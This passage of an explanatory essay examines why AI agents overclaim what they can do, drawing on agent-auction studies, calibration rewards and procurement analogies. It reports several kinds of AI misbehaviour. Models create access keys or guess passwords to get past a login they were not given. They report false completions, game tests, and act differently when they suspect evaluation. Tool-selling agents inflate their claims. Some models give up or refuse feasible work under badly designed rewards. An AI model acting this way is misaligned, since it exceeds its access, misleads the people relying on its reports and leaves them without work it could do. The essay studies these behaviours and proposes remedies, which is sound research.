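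Cheating on impossible problems has fallen less than the other two. Telling the models not to cheat lowered the rate to 20% for Mythos Preview, the newer model, but only to 37.5% for Opus 4.6, so the newer model's behaviour depended more on its instructions.

Another Claude model tested Mythos 5.1 and its predecessors for bad behaviour in about 4,100 simulated sessions. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 made fewer false completion claims than earlier models, but was less honest under pressure. It was also more likely to assert something it knew to be false if instructed to and the harm seemed low.

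Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. An examination of the model's internal activity linked such a suspicion to a decision the model made in 35% of the sessions with Mythos 5.1 and 43% of those with the later Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic has not shown how much such suspicion changes the results, or in which direction.

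Not all the evidence points to improvement. Yang and colleagues cite Tang and colleagues' analysis of developers' conversations with agents, in which inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the agents' misbehaviour. That share could grow even if inaccurate reports became rarer, provided other misbehaviour declined faster.

### When trying is the right choice

Anthropic describes training tasks that opened on a login screen without giving the model a password, an obstacle no agent could miss. The reward was automatic and did not depend on human approval. It favoured models that got in anyway, by guessing common passwords or, in more extreme cases, creating new access keys. Anthropic then tested its models on different tasks with the same problem. Every model tried to guess the login details in every run, and Mythos 5.1 tried something more serious in about 20% of runs. The models noticed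 the obstacle but tried to get past it because training had rewarded them for doing so.

An attempt can still be worthwhile when success is unlikely. It pays on average when:

chance of success × value of success > cost of trying

A high continuation rate is not always a sign of bad judgement, because even a small chance of success can justify the extra tokens. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 used about 1,300 tokens when it stopped and 6,000 when it carried on and failed. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, carrying on costs an extra 4.7 cents. About 5% of the supposedly infeasible tasks in the annotators' sample could in fact be done. If the agent would succeed at all of those, trying makes sense for any task worth more than about 90 cents.

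This calculation assumes that a failed attempt does no damage, but guessing passwords can lock an account or break the law. It also assumes that the agent admits the failure. In the coding sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, users sent an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out a false claim, which could easily be a greater loss than the wasted tokens.

In the database example, the agent should try to open one encrypted payment table at six o'clock, before it copies anything. The test takes seconds and changes nothing. If the table won't open, the employee still has the evening to reach the administrator who holds the key. An agent that leaves the payment records until last may not find this out until four in the morning, when nobody is available to help.

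## What happens when AI agents bid for work

Several research groups have built markets in which AI agents bid for tasks. Each agent states a price, its chance of success or both, and a fixed rule assigns the work based on those statements. If agents differ more in their claims about themselves than in their abilities, such a rule should favour overconfident agents.

### Turning a forecast into a bid

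Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, showed six models 93 software repairs and asked for two forecasts on each: the chance of fixing it in one attempt, and the number of tokens the attempt would use. They compared the forecasts with real attempts and then converted them into bids:

break-even bid = (token cost + penalty × (1 − *p*)) / *p*

Here *p* is the model's forecast chance of success, and the penalty for failure is $2. If the forecasts are right, a bidder paid this amount for each success and charged the penalty for each failure breaks even on average.

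Gemini 3 Pro Preview predicted it would complete 92.9% of the repairs but completed 80.6%. Excluding token costs, its bid would be 48 cents based on the actual rate and 15 cents based on the predicted one. Underestimating token use also lowers a bid, and Gemini predicted about 1,800 tokens per task but used about 56,000.

Each auction had only one bidder. A program drew a secret maximum price between $0 and $1, and the model won if its bid was lower. A winning model received the secret price, not its own bid, so the model had no reason to bid anything but its break-even amount.

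| Model | Average forecast | Actual success rate | Auctions won | Reported profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% | $0.303 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% | $0.080 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 29.3% | $0.064 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% | $0.050 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 5.3% | $0.007 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% | $0.006 |

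Gemini and GPT-5.2 were equally good at the repairs, but Gemini won about 16 times as many auctions. With a $2 penalty, any forecast below two thirds produces a bid above $1, which can't win. GPT-5.2's average forecast was below two thirds, so it won only when it was unusually confident.

### When overconfidence pays

Gemini's profit depends on what a failure costs, although it looks like a reward for overconfidence. The table compares the two bids for a model that succeeds 80.6% of the time, assuming it makes the same forecast for every task and tokens are free.

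| Forecast | Bid | Auctions won | Profit per auction if each failure costs $2 | Profit per auction if failures cost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% (accurate) | $0.48 | 52% | 11 cents | 31 cents |
| 92.9% (overconfident) | $0.15 | 85% | 6 cents | 39 cents |

The overconfident bidder wins extra contracts that pay between 15 and 48 cents. On a 30-cent contract, it earns an average of 24 cents from its successes and owes an average of 39 cents for its failures, so it would do better to lose the auction. If failures carried no penalty, the extra contracts would only add to its earnings. Gemini's reported earnings of 30 cents are far above the 6 cents it would have made after paying for its failures, so the reported figure probably doesn't include the penalty.

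A high success rate also protected Gemini from losses. Even with the penalty, a model that bids 15 cents makes a profit if it succeeds at least 78% of the time. On the harder repairs in Kaddour and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Pro forecast a 99% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. With that forecast, it would bid 2 cents, win almost every auction and lose an average of about $1.45 per contract.

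Bidders might become more cautious after such losses, as some models did in the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues. But *MarketBench* calculated every bid from forecasts the models had made beforehand, so bidders could not learn from their results.

In *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, Fradkin and Krishnan gave each model a short record of its performance on the other tasks, including its success rate and how over- or underconfident it had been. The average forecast rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual success rate of 79.0%, and the calibration error fell from 0.11 to 0.06. Gemini won fewer auctions and OpenAI's models won more. But the average profit fell from 8.5 cents to 8.2, and remained about 23 cents below what the models would have earned if they had known which repairs they could do. The researchers explain that the record showed models how good they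 were in general but not which tasks suited them.

### Putting the models in competition

The six models also competed directly for 50 of the repairs. Each one stated a price and a chance of success, and the best score won:

score = *p* × (value of the task − price) − (1 − *p*) × penalty − expected cost

The bidder supplies *p*, so claiming a higher chance of success raises the score by both increasing the expected benefit and reducing the expected penalty. Fradkin and Krishnan made the penalty larger for bidders who claimed more. But the score multiplies that penalty by the bidder's stated chance of failing, so a claim of 90% still leads to a deduction only a third as large as a claim of 60% does.

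The market solved 29 of the 50 tasks in one run and 23 in another. Fradkin and Krishnan attribute the drop mainly to Gemini, which bid aggressively, often won tasks that better-suited models could have taken, and performed poorly. When a single model assigned the tasks instead of an auction, the models solved 27. When the bidders received their past records, the market solved 28. Two runs of the same market differed by six tasks, so these results can't establish which method is best.

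### Correcting confidence before the auction

Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, adjust each model's stated confidence before comparing bids. Their system divides a question into steps and asks two models how confident they are about each step. It uses past questions with known answers to correct the stated confidence into a more realistic probability, then gives the step to the model with the better combination of corrected confidence and cost. In the main tests, cost carried almost no weight. The table shows the percentage of each test that the system got right.

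| Test | Better single model | Model chosen at random | Auction on stated confidence | Auction on corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.5 | 76.7 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 68.1 | 66.3 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| SPIQA (scientific papers and figures) | 48.2 | 44.4 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3 | 50.0 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

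On four of the five tests, choosing by stated confidence was worse than always using the better model, and on SciCode and MathVision it was no better than choosing at random. This is a form of the winner's curse, in which the winning bid tends to be an overestimate. Correcting the stated confidence can change which model is chosen, because the correction doesn't lower every model's confidence equally.

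The benefit of the correction is less certain than the harm from leaving it out. AIME has only 30 questions, so the improvement there is one more right answer. The MMLU-Pro result came from a version that learned the correct answers as it went along. Without them it scored 70.7%, barely more than the 70.0% the better model scored alone when it divided questions into steps. The largest gain was on SPIQA, where one model was better at finding the relevant material and the other at reasoning about it.

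The correction also needs past questions that resemble the new ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it helped little on SciCode because they had fitted it to competitive programming problems, which differ from scientific code.

### Bidding on price alone

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) studies price competition in AI-Work, a simulated freelance market. Bidding a low price differs from overclaiming, because the bidder makes no claim about whether it can do the job. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve its skills. The platform ranks bids by reputation and price. Apart from some random variation, an agent that halves its price can beat a rival whose reputation is up to 59% higher. In the main experiments, a hidden skill score determines the quality of an agent's work, and the agents don't actually do the jobs.

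GPT-OSS-120B bid the lowest of eight language models, winning jobs at an average of 55% of the client's budget. It gained the largest market share (15.0%) and earned the most. GPT-5 came second, with winning bids at 74% of budget. GPT-OSS-120B also had one of the best reputations, so its low prices did not reflect poor work.

Chiu and colleagues then had the platform publish the previous round's winning prices. Agents undercut one another, and winning bids towards the end of the simulation averaged 61% of budget, compared with 71% when prices stayed secret. Agents also spent less time training.

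In another comparison, the platform paid either the full agreed price or that price multiplied by a quality score. When it paid the full price regardless, poor work could damage an agent's reputation but didn't reduce its pay for that job. Linking pay to quality raised the clients' average benefit from 0.31 to 0.66 on the simulation's scale. It also tended to make agents train more, though this depended on how the reputation system worked.

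A market that asks sellers about their ability can also tie payment to results. In *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026) score each seller as the task's value times the seller's stated chance of success, minus the seller's cost. The winner receives the task's full value only if the buyer accepts the work, but pays the runner-up's score whether or not the buyer accepts it.

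Suppose a task is worth 100 and the best rival scores 50. A seller with a 50% chance of success and a cost of 10 would score 40 if it reported its chances honestly, and would lose. If it claims a 90% chance, it scores 80 and wins. It then gains 50 if it succeeds and loses 50 if it fails, so after its costs it is 10 worse off on average than if it had told the truth.

But the payment depends on the buyer's verdict, which may be wrong. Chen and colleagues note that a seller will therefore bid according to its chance of being accepted, not its chance of succeeding at the task. If the employee never opens the payment records, an agent that promises to move the whole database could still profit.

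### Agents that write their own advertisements

The agents in the markets described so far gave a number, but in *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), seller agents described their tools in words. The researchers took ten real data-collection tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram, and first ran every tool on every target to see which of 360 questions per platform it could answer. A seller agent, told only to get its tool chosen more often, then wrote each tool's description, and a buyer agent chose a tool for each question using only the descriptions. After each round, the sellers saw every description and how often buyers had chosen each tool, and could rewrite their own descriptions.

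Sellers running on each of the five models tested came to claim more types of data than their original descriptions did, including some that their tools usually failed to return. On Amazon, the original descriptions averaged 0.4 such overclaims. After 19 rewrites, the average was between 0.9 and 1.6 for four of the models and 5.6 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

With the first four, buyers still found what they needed about as often as before. Some of the added claims were true, and detailed descriptions helped buyers identify the useful tools. The Gemini sellers, however, copied the most popular descriptions until buyers could hardly distinguish the tools and mostly took whichever came first in the list. On Amazon, buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from random choice. At the start, no buyers chose the tools that could answer almost nothing, but these tools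 later made up between a quarter and two fifths of buyers' choices on the two platforms.

Economists call a market in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones a market for lemons. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) argues that networks of agents will become one if nobody verifies the agents' claims, because reliable agents will earn no more than unreliable ones and will stop paying for the extra reliability. Tang and colleagues' experiment supports only the first part of this argument, about earnings, because its sellers could change their tools' descriptions but not the tools themselves.

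### Choosing a model and changing one

Overconfident bidders won more work in *MarketBench*, and trusting stated confidence led to worse choices in most of *Agora*'s tests. But both select among models that are already trained and don't change them, whereas preference training does. GPT-5.2 loses most of its auctions, but those losses would not make its later forecasts less cautious.

The tool sellers' behavior more closely resembles training, because they rewrote their claims after seeing which ones buyers had chosen. Still, each round began with the same model and no memory of earlier rounds, so only the descriptions changed. Tang and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which El and Zou trained models to win sales or votes and found that the models became more deceptive. This is more direct evidence that rewarding a model for being chosen can make it less honest, although sales pitches and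 campaign messages are not promises to complete a task.

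## Ways to make overclaiming unprofitable

The argument from preference training works only if all five of its premises are at least partly true, so a developer can reduce overclaiming by making any one of them less true. Public buyers have tried similar remedies against low bids and low estimates, and each remedy has drawbacks.

| Premise under attack | Remedy in procurement | Remedy in training | Main cost |
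|---|---|---|---|
| No later penalty cancels the gain | Performance bonds | Rewards based on later outcomes | Higher bids; slow and sparse feedback |
| Claims err upward, and training reinforces them | Making forecasters pay for overruns | Rewards for accurate forecasts | Padded estimates; lost accuracy if the reward is badly designed |
| Judges favour the optimistic claim | Estimates from past projects; screening of very low bids | Track records; checks on unusual claims | Less attention to what is special about the job |
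| Judges cannot see the outcome | Payment only on completion | Delayed judgement and automatic checks | Time and money |

### Penalties for broken promises

A performance bond is a sum that a contractor forfeits if it abandons the job. Birulin explains that the US Miller Act of 1935 requires one for federal construction contracts worth more than $100,000. A surety company checks that the contractor has the skill and money to do the work, then guarantees the payment.

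The small firm in the earlier example had only 5 to lose. It could bid 85 for a database move equally likely to cost 80 or 120 because it would abandon the job if the cost turned out to be 120. The table shows what happens if the buyer demands a larger bond, again assuming that a default costs the buyer an extra 10.

| Bond | Break-even bid | Does the firm finish if the cost is 120? | Buyer's average cost |
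|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85 | No | 105 |
| 15 | 95 | No | 105 |
| 20 | 100 | Yes | 100 |

With a bond of 20, the firm loses 20 whether it finishes the expensive job or abandons it, so it has no reason to quit. The winning bid rises by 15, but the buyer pays 5 less on average. Birulin proves a similar result for a model with a range of possible overruns. Larger bonds raise bids, reduce defaults and lower the buyer's expected cost, until the bond is large enough to prevent default altogether. That bond can be smaller than the largest possible overrun, because a contractor who quits also gives up the payment for finishing.

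The result depends on defaults being costly for the buyer. Birulin notes that Waehrer reached the opposite conclusion about bonds with an earlier auction model, in which the seller recovers the full value after a default. Birulin also assumes that every contractor can afford the bond. If a large bond kept out firms with little money, the buyer might pay more because fewer firms would compete.

In training, a developer can wait until the job ends and subtract a penalty if the agent promised the whole job and didn't deliver it. The penalty makes a false promise unprofitable when:

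share of jobs checked × chance of failure × penalty > reward gained by promising

In the earlier worked example, an overclaim that judges never caught had a reward advantage of 0.62. If the job is certain to fail, a penalty above 0.62 is enough to deter the overclaim when the developer checks every job, but the penalty must exceed 6.2 when the developer checks one in ten. Doubling these penalties would also deter the model from promising to finish jobs when it has less than an even chance of success. Unlike a fine, the penalty isn't limited by what the offender owns, so the developer can set it as high as necessary. But rare, heavy penalties make training noisy, because two identical promises can receive very different rewards.

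Waiting for outcomes also slows training. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of models that predict events, describes outcome rewards as sparse and delayed, and notes that a yes-or-no result reveals little about which step helped. An agent that runs 400 commands overnight and fails gets one piece of feedback the next morning. The developer could reward progress along the way, but an agent can appear to be making progress when it isn't.

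### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Some governments make forecasters share the cost of their errors. *Truth and Lies About Megaprojects* (Flyvbjerg, 2007) describes a British rule under which a local authority pays half of any overrun within the allowance in the estimate and all of any overrun above it. The rule makes a low estimate expensive, but an authority can protect itself by padding the estimate, and only the risk of losing approval discourages it from doing so.

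A proper scoring rule penalises errors in both directions, so that a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probability. The Brier score is one example. Suppose an agent has a chance *p* of success and reports a chance *c*. Counting success as 1 and failure as 0:

reward = 1 − (*c* − outcome)²

average reward = 1 − *p*(1 − *c*)² − (1 − *p*)*c*²

average reward = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)²

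Only the last term depends on the agent's reported chance of success, *c*, and it reduces the average reward least when *c* equals the true chance, *p*. If the database move has a 5% chance of success, an agent that reports 95% earns 0.81 less on average than one that reports 5%.

This reward has a serious flaw if a developer uses it alone. An agent can earn the maximum by failing on purpose and predicting the failure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by also giving one point for a correct answer. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Its reward is:

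reward = correctness − (*c* − correctness)²

An honest model then earns *p*² on average, where *p* is its real chance of being right, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating *p* accurately. This method compares answers with known correct ones, whereas Leng and colleagues' corrections relied on a reward model's scores.

Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on questions that required combining facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from many of the questions. When rewarded only for correctness, the model answered 63.0% correctly and had a calibration error of 0.37. With the calibration reward, it answered 62.1% correctly and the error fell to 0.03. Its confidence scores also separated correct from incorrect answers better, with AUROC rising from 0.50 to 0.69.

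The calibration reward mattered much more than asking the model to think about its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues told the ordinary model to do this, its calibration error fell only to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 0.09 even when it skipped that reasoning. The improvement carried over less well to unfamiliar questions, with a calibration error of 0.21 on six other question sets, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training. The model also sometimes expressed high confidence in several contradictory answers to the same question.

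The balance between the two parts of the reward is delicate. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model on similar questions with several rewards. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
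| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Brier score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When the Brier score counts double, an honest answer earns *p*(2*p* − 1) on average, where *p* is the model's chance of being right. This is negative when *p* is below one half, so the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns nothing. The model learned to give up on hard questions, with replies such as "Unknown" and a confidence of 0. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, doubling the Brier score reduced accuracy to almost zero.

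### Scoring an agent against the final outcome

An agent needs to forecast the result of a long job, which is harder than judging an answer it has just written. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* tested a reward for such forecasts in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model attempted each task six times and stated its chance of success at every step. After each attempt, the reward scored all those estimates against the result.

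Four versions of the reward cut the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the model still completed about 20% of its tasks. Much of the improvement came from the model learning that failure was common. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only 6% of its steps came from successful attempts.

The model also learned something about particular tasks. At the first step, before the game had responded to any action, AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. In the 10% of early steps where the model was most confident, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. But the model did not become reliably better at predicting which of several attempts at the same task would succeed, though it did improve at this in the early steps of a second game, TextWorld.

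The models were small and played text games, and a live test on a simulated shopping site was inconclusive. The training also rewarded the number a model stated, which may not match the sentence an employee reads.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) first train a model's numerical confidence, then have another model rewrite the first model's replies so that the wording matches the numbers. Their training gives extra weight to replies whose quality the model judged accurately, which improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning.

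However, Liu and colleagues mainly want the stated confidence to match the model's internal confidence, which they estimate by sampling several replies and measuring how much the replies agree. If the model overlooks the missing key every time, its replies will all agree, and a confident promise will count as faithful. Their reward includes a smaller term for factual accuracy, which could correct this if the developer knows how the job ended.

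### Using the record instead of the promise

Judges who favour optimistic claims give them more weight than they deserve. A buyer can avoid this by setting the claim aside and looking at how similar jobs turned out. Flyvbjerg (2005), in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, describes a method for this called reference class forecasting:

1. Choose a class of past projects that is large enough to give reliable statistics but similar enough to the new project.
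2. Find the distribution of outcomes in that class.
3. Place the new project in that distribution, and depart from the typical outcome only if there is a good reason.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked with a team writing a school curriculum. The members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and took eight years. The expert had known this history but hadn't used it in the first estimate.

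For British rail projects, the method adds 40% to the usual cost estimate if the funder accepts an even chance of an overrun, and 68% if the funder accepts only a 10% chance. In 2006, forecasters used data from 68 earlier rail projects to apply the method to the Zuiderzee Line, a proposed Dutch railway. The promoter had estimated a cost of €4.08 billion. The forecast based on the earlier projects was €5.66 billion, or €6.70 billion for a 20% risk of overrun.

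The Netherlands never built the line, so nobody can check which estimate was closer. Flyvbjerg wrote in 2005 that the method had proved more accurate than conventional forecasting, but he had no completed infrastructure project to cite. Both the 2005 paper and the 2007 lecture say it was too early to tell whether the reforms in Britain and elsewhere would work. Promoters might also lower their estimates further because they know the ministry will add 40%. Flyvbjerg therefore considers better incentives more important than better methods.

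A company could use an agent's track record in the same way. Suppose its agent has completed 300 of 400 database moves, including six of the 20 that involved encrypted tables. Its success rate is 75% across all moves and 30% on those with encrypted tables. The second rate is more relevant to the employee's job, but it is based on only 20 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

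Agents also change faster than railways, so a judge relying on last year's record would reject promises that a new model could keep. And a record describes performance on a class of jobs rather than the particular job at hand, which is why showing models their own history in *MarketBench* didn't help them choose better tasks.

### Screening the most optimistic bids

A buyer can also refuse to reward the most extreme bid. Authorities may reject a bid that seems abnormally low, or ask the bidder to justify it. Italy went further and, Birulin notes, required average-bid tenders by law between 1998 and 2006. In these tenders, roughly speaking, the bid closest to an average of all the bids wins. A 2006 reform let authorities choose the lowest bid instead.

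The economist Francesco Decarolis compared lowest-bid and average-bid tenders in Italy and found that lowest-bid tenders brought lower winning prices but worse performance. Renegotiation after the award cancelled out part of the saving. Average-bid tenders therefore seem to prevent some of the harm from unrealistic bids, though the buyer pays more at the start.

The earlier example of five contractors shows where the extra cost comes from. When real differences and estimation errors were equally large, the lowest estimate averaged 83.6 and that contractor's true cost averaged 91.8. If the buyer chose the middle estimate, both figures would average 100. The buyer would no longer be disappointed, but would lose the advantage of hiring a cheaper contractor. The buyer would do better to hire the lowest bidder and budget for 91.8. The average-bid rule also gives contractors a reason to guess what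 their rivals will bid, so bids may stop reflecting costs.

A developer could apply the same idea to several replies from one model. If nine replies mention the missing key and one promises the whole database, the promise is suspect. But if only one of the ten mentions the key, a rule that favours the typical reply will reject the only honest one. Unusual claims are therefore a better guide to which jobs to check than to which replies to reward.

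### Letting judges see the result

In Birulin's model, the buyer pays the contractor only after the work is complete. The equivalent in training is to have judges compare replies after the jobs have ended. Judges don't have to wait for the outcome every time. In the worked example, training left overclaiming unchanged when judges caught 27% of overclaims. If they catch 90% when they see the outcome and 5% when they don't, they would reach 27% by seeing the outcome for about 26% of overclaims.

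| Comparisons judged after the outcome | Overclaims caught | Overclaims after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 94% |
| One in four | 26% | 12% |
| One in three | 33% | 3% |

The developer must choose the delayed comparisons at random. If judges saw outcomes only for short jobs, the agent could learn to make honest claims about those and overclaim on jobs that run overnight. Delayed comparisons also take time and resources. To compare the partial offer with the full promise fairly, the developer has to run both on separate copies of the database and wait until eight the next morning. RLHS proposes a less demanding substitute, which is to simulate what happens after the conversation and then ask for a judgement, though the quality of that judgement is limited by the quality of the simulation.

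Tools can check some claims immediately. A script can try to open one payment record before the judge compares the promises. When an agent says it has finished, a script can compare its closing message with the state of the database, as Advani did for customer-service agents. These checks are more reliable than telling another model to look for bugs, an instruction that made GPT-5.2-Codex almost equally suspicious of good and bad work. But Wen and colleagues' programming model learned to pass simple tests without writing better programs, so a developer should keep some checks out of training and use them to test the agent afterwards.

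Judges also need instructions on how to treat refusals. They could give full credit for a correct refusal that names the obstacle, provided the agent could not have done any useful part of the task. In the database example, moving everything except the payment records would be very useful, so an offer to do that should score higher than a refusal to start.

To follow these instructions, judges have to know which tasks are infeasible. Cheng and colleagues' method of removing a necessary tool can produce such tasks, each paired with its original. The agent earns credit for finishing the original task and for stopping at the altered one. But a few of the altered tasks were still feasible, and an agent that finds a legitimate way around the missing tool should get credit even if the task is labeled infeasible.

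### When agents claim too little

If a developer rewards refusals without checking whether the job was feasible, the agent may learn to decline work it could do. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of the feasible jobs it attempts and at none of the infeasible ones. It earns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The table gives its average reward under three rules for refusals.

| Reward for refusing | Feasible job: attempt | Feasible job: refuse | Infeasible job: attempt | Infeasible job: refuse | Best policy |
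|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Attempt everything |
| 1 for any refusal | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Refuse everything |
| 1 for a correct refusal | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Attempt feasible jobs and refuse the rest |

In the first row, the agent neither gains nor loses by refusing infeasible jobs, so any uncertainty about feasibility favours an attempt. A smaller reward for unchecked refusals would do less harm than the one in the second row. If every refusal earned 0.5, the agent would still attempt these feasible jobs, but it would decline any job with less than a 50% chance of success, even if trying took almost no effort.

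Checking feasibility doesn't fully remove the problem, because the agent may not know whether its job is feasible. Under the third rule, it does best to refuse any job it thinks is more than 44% likely to be infeasible. Most jobs just above that threshold are feasible, so the agent will turn down a good deal of work it could have attempted. Getting better at telling feasible jobs from infeasible ones would reduce this loss, but a different reward would only move the threshold.

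Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, estimate how large the loss can be for factual questions. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and can decline to answer. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Its AUROC was 0.71, near the bottom of the 0.70 to 0.85 range they found in studies of real models. At 0.85, it would still withhold about 28%. The loss became negligible only at 0.95 or more. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested discriminated less well than the simulated model, so cautious coding agents might have to decline an even larger share of the tasks they could finish.

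Yona and colleagues propose that models should answer and say how sure they are, which keeps the useful answers and warns people about the doubtful ones. An agent can do the same by offering to do part of a task or by stating its doubts about finishing it. But the warnings help only if they vary with the risk. If the agent attaches the same warning to every job, the employee can't use it to judge how risky tonight's move is.

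Understatement can also come from the reward. If a reward penalizes broken promises but not excessive caution, an agent can protect itself by promising little. Tan and colleagues designed a range of rewards under which a model always does best by stating its confidence honestly, but errors in one direction are penalized more than errors in the other. Models trained with rewards that were harsher on overconfidence generally stated lower confidence. In theory, none of these rewards gives a model a reason to answer badly, but the one harshest on overconfidence reduced accuracy on easier problems in a difficult mathematics set from 53% to 33%.

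There is evidence that rewards for admitting uncertainty can also produce overconfidence and reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developer wanted. *UCPO*, a method presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, aims to prevent this by adjusting the weight on uncertainty during training as the model improves and according to how hard each problem is.

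The right amount of caution also depends on the job. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty for wrong answers builds a single confidence threshold into the model, so a developer who wants a different one generally has to retrain it or choose another model. The paper's method trains a model to follow a stated confidence target. The employee could then require near-certainty before the agent works on the payment records, but accept a 50% chance of success when it drafts a script that someone will test in the morning.
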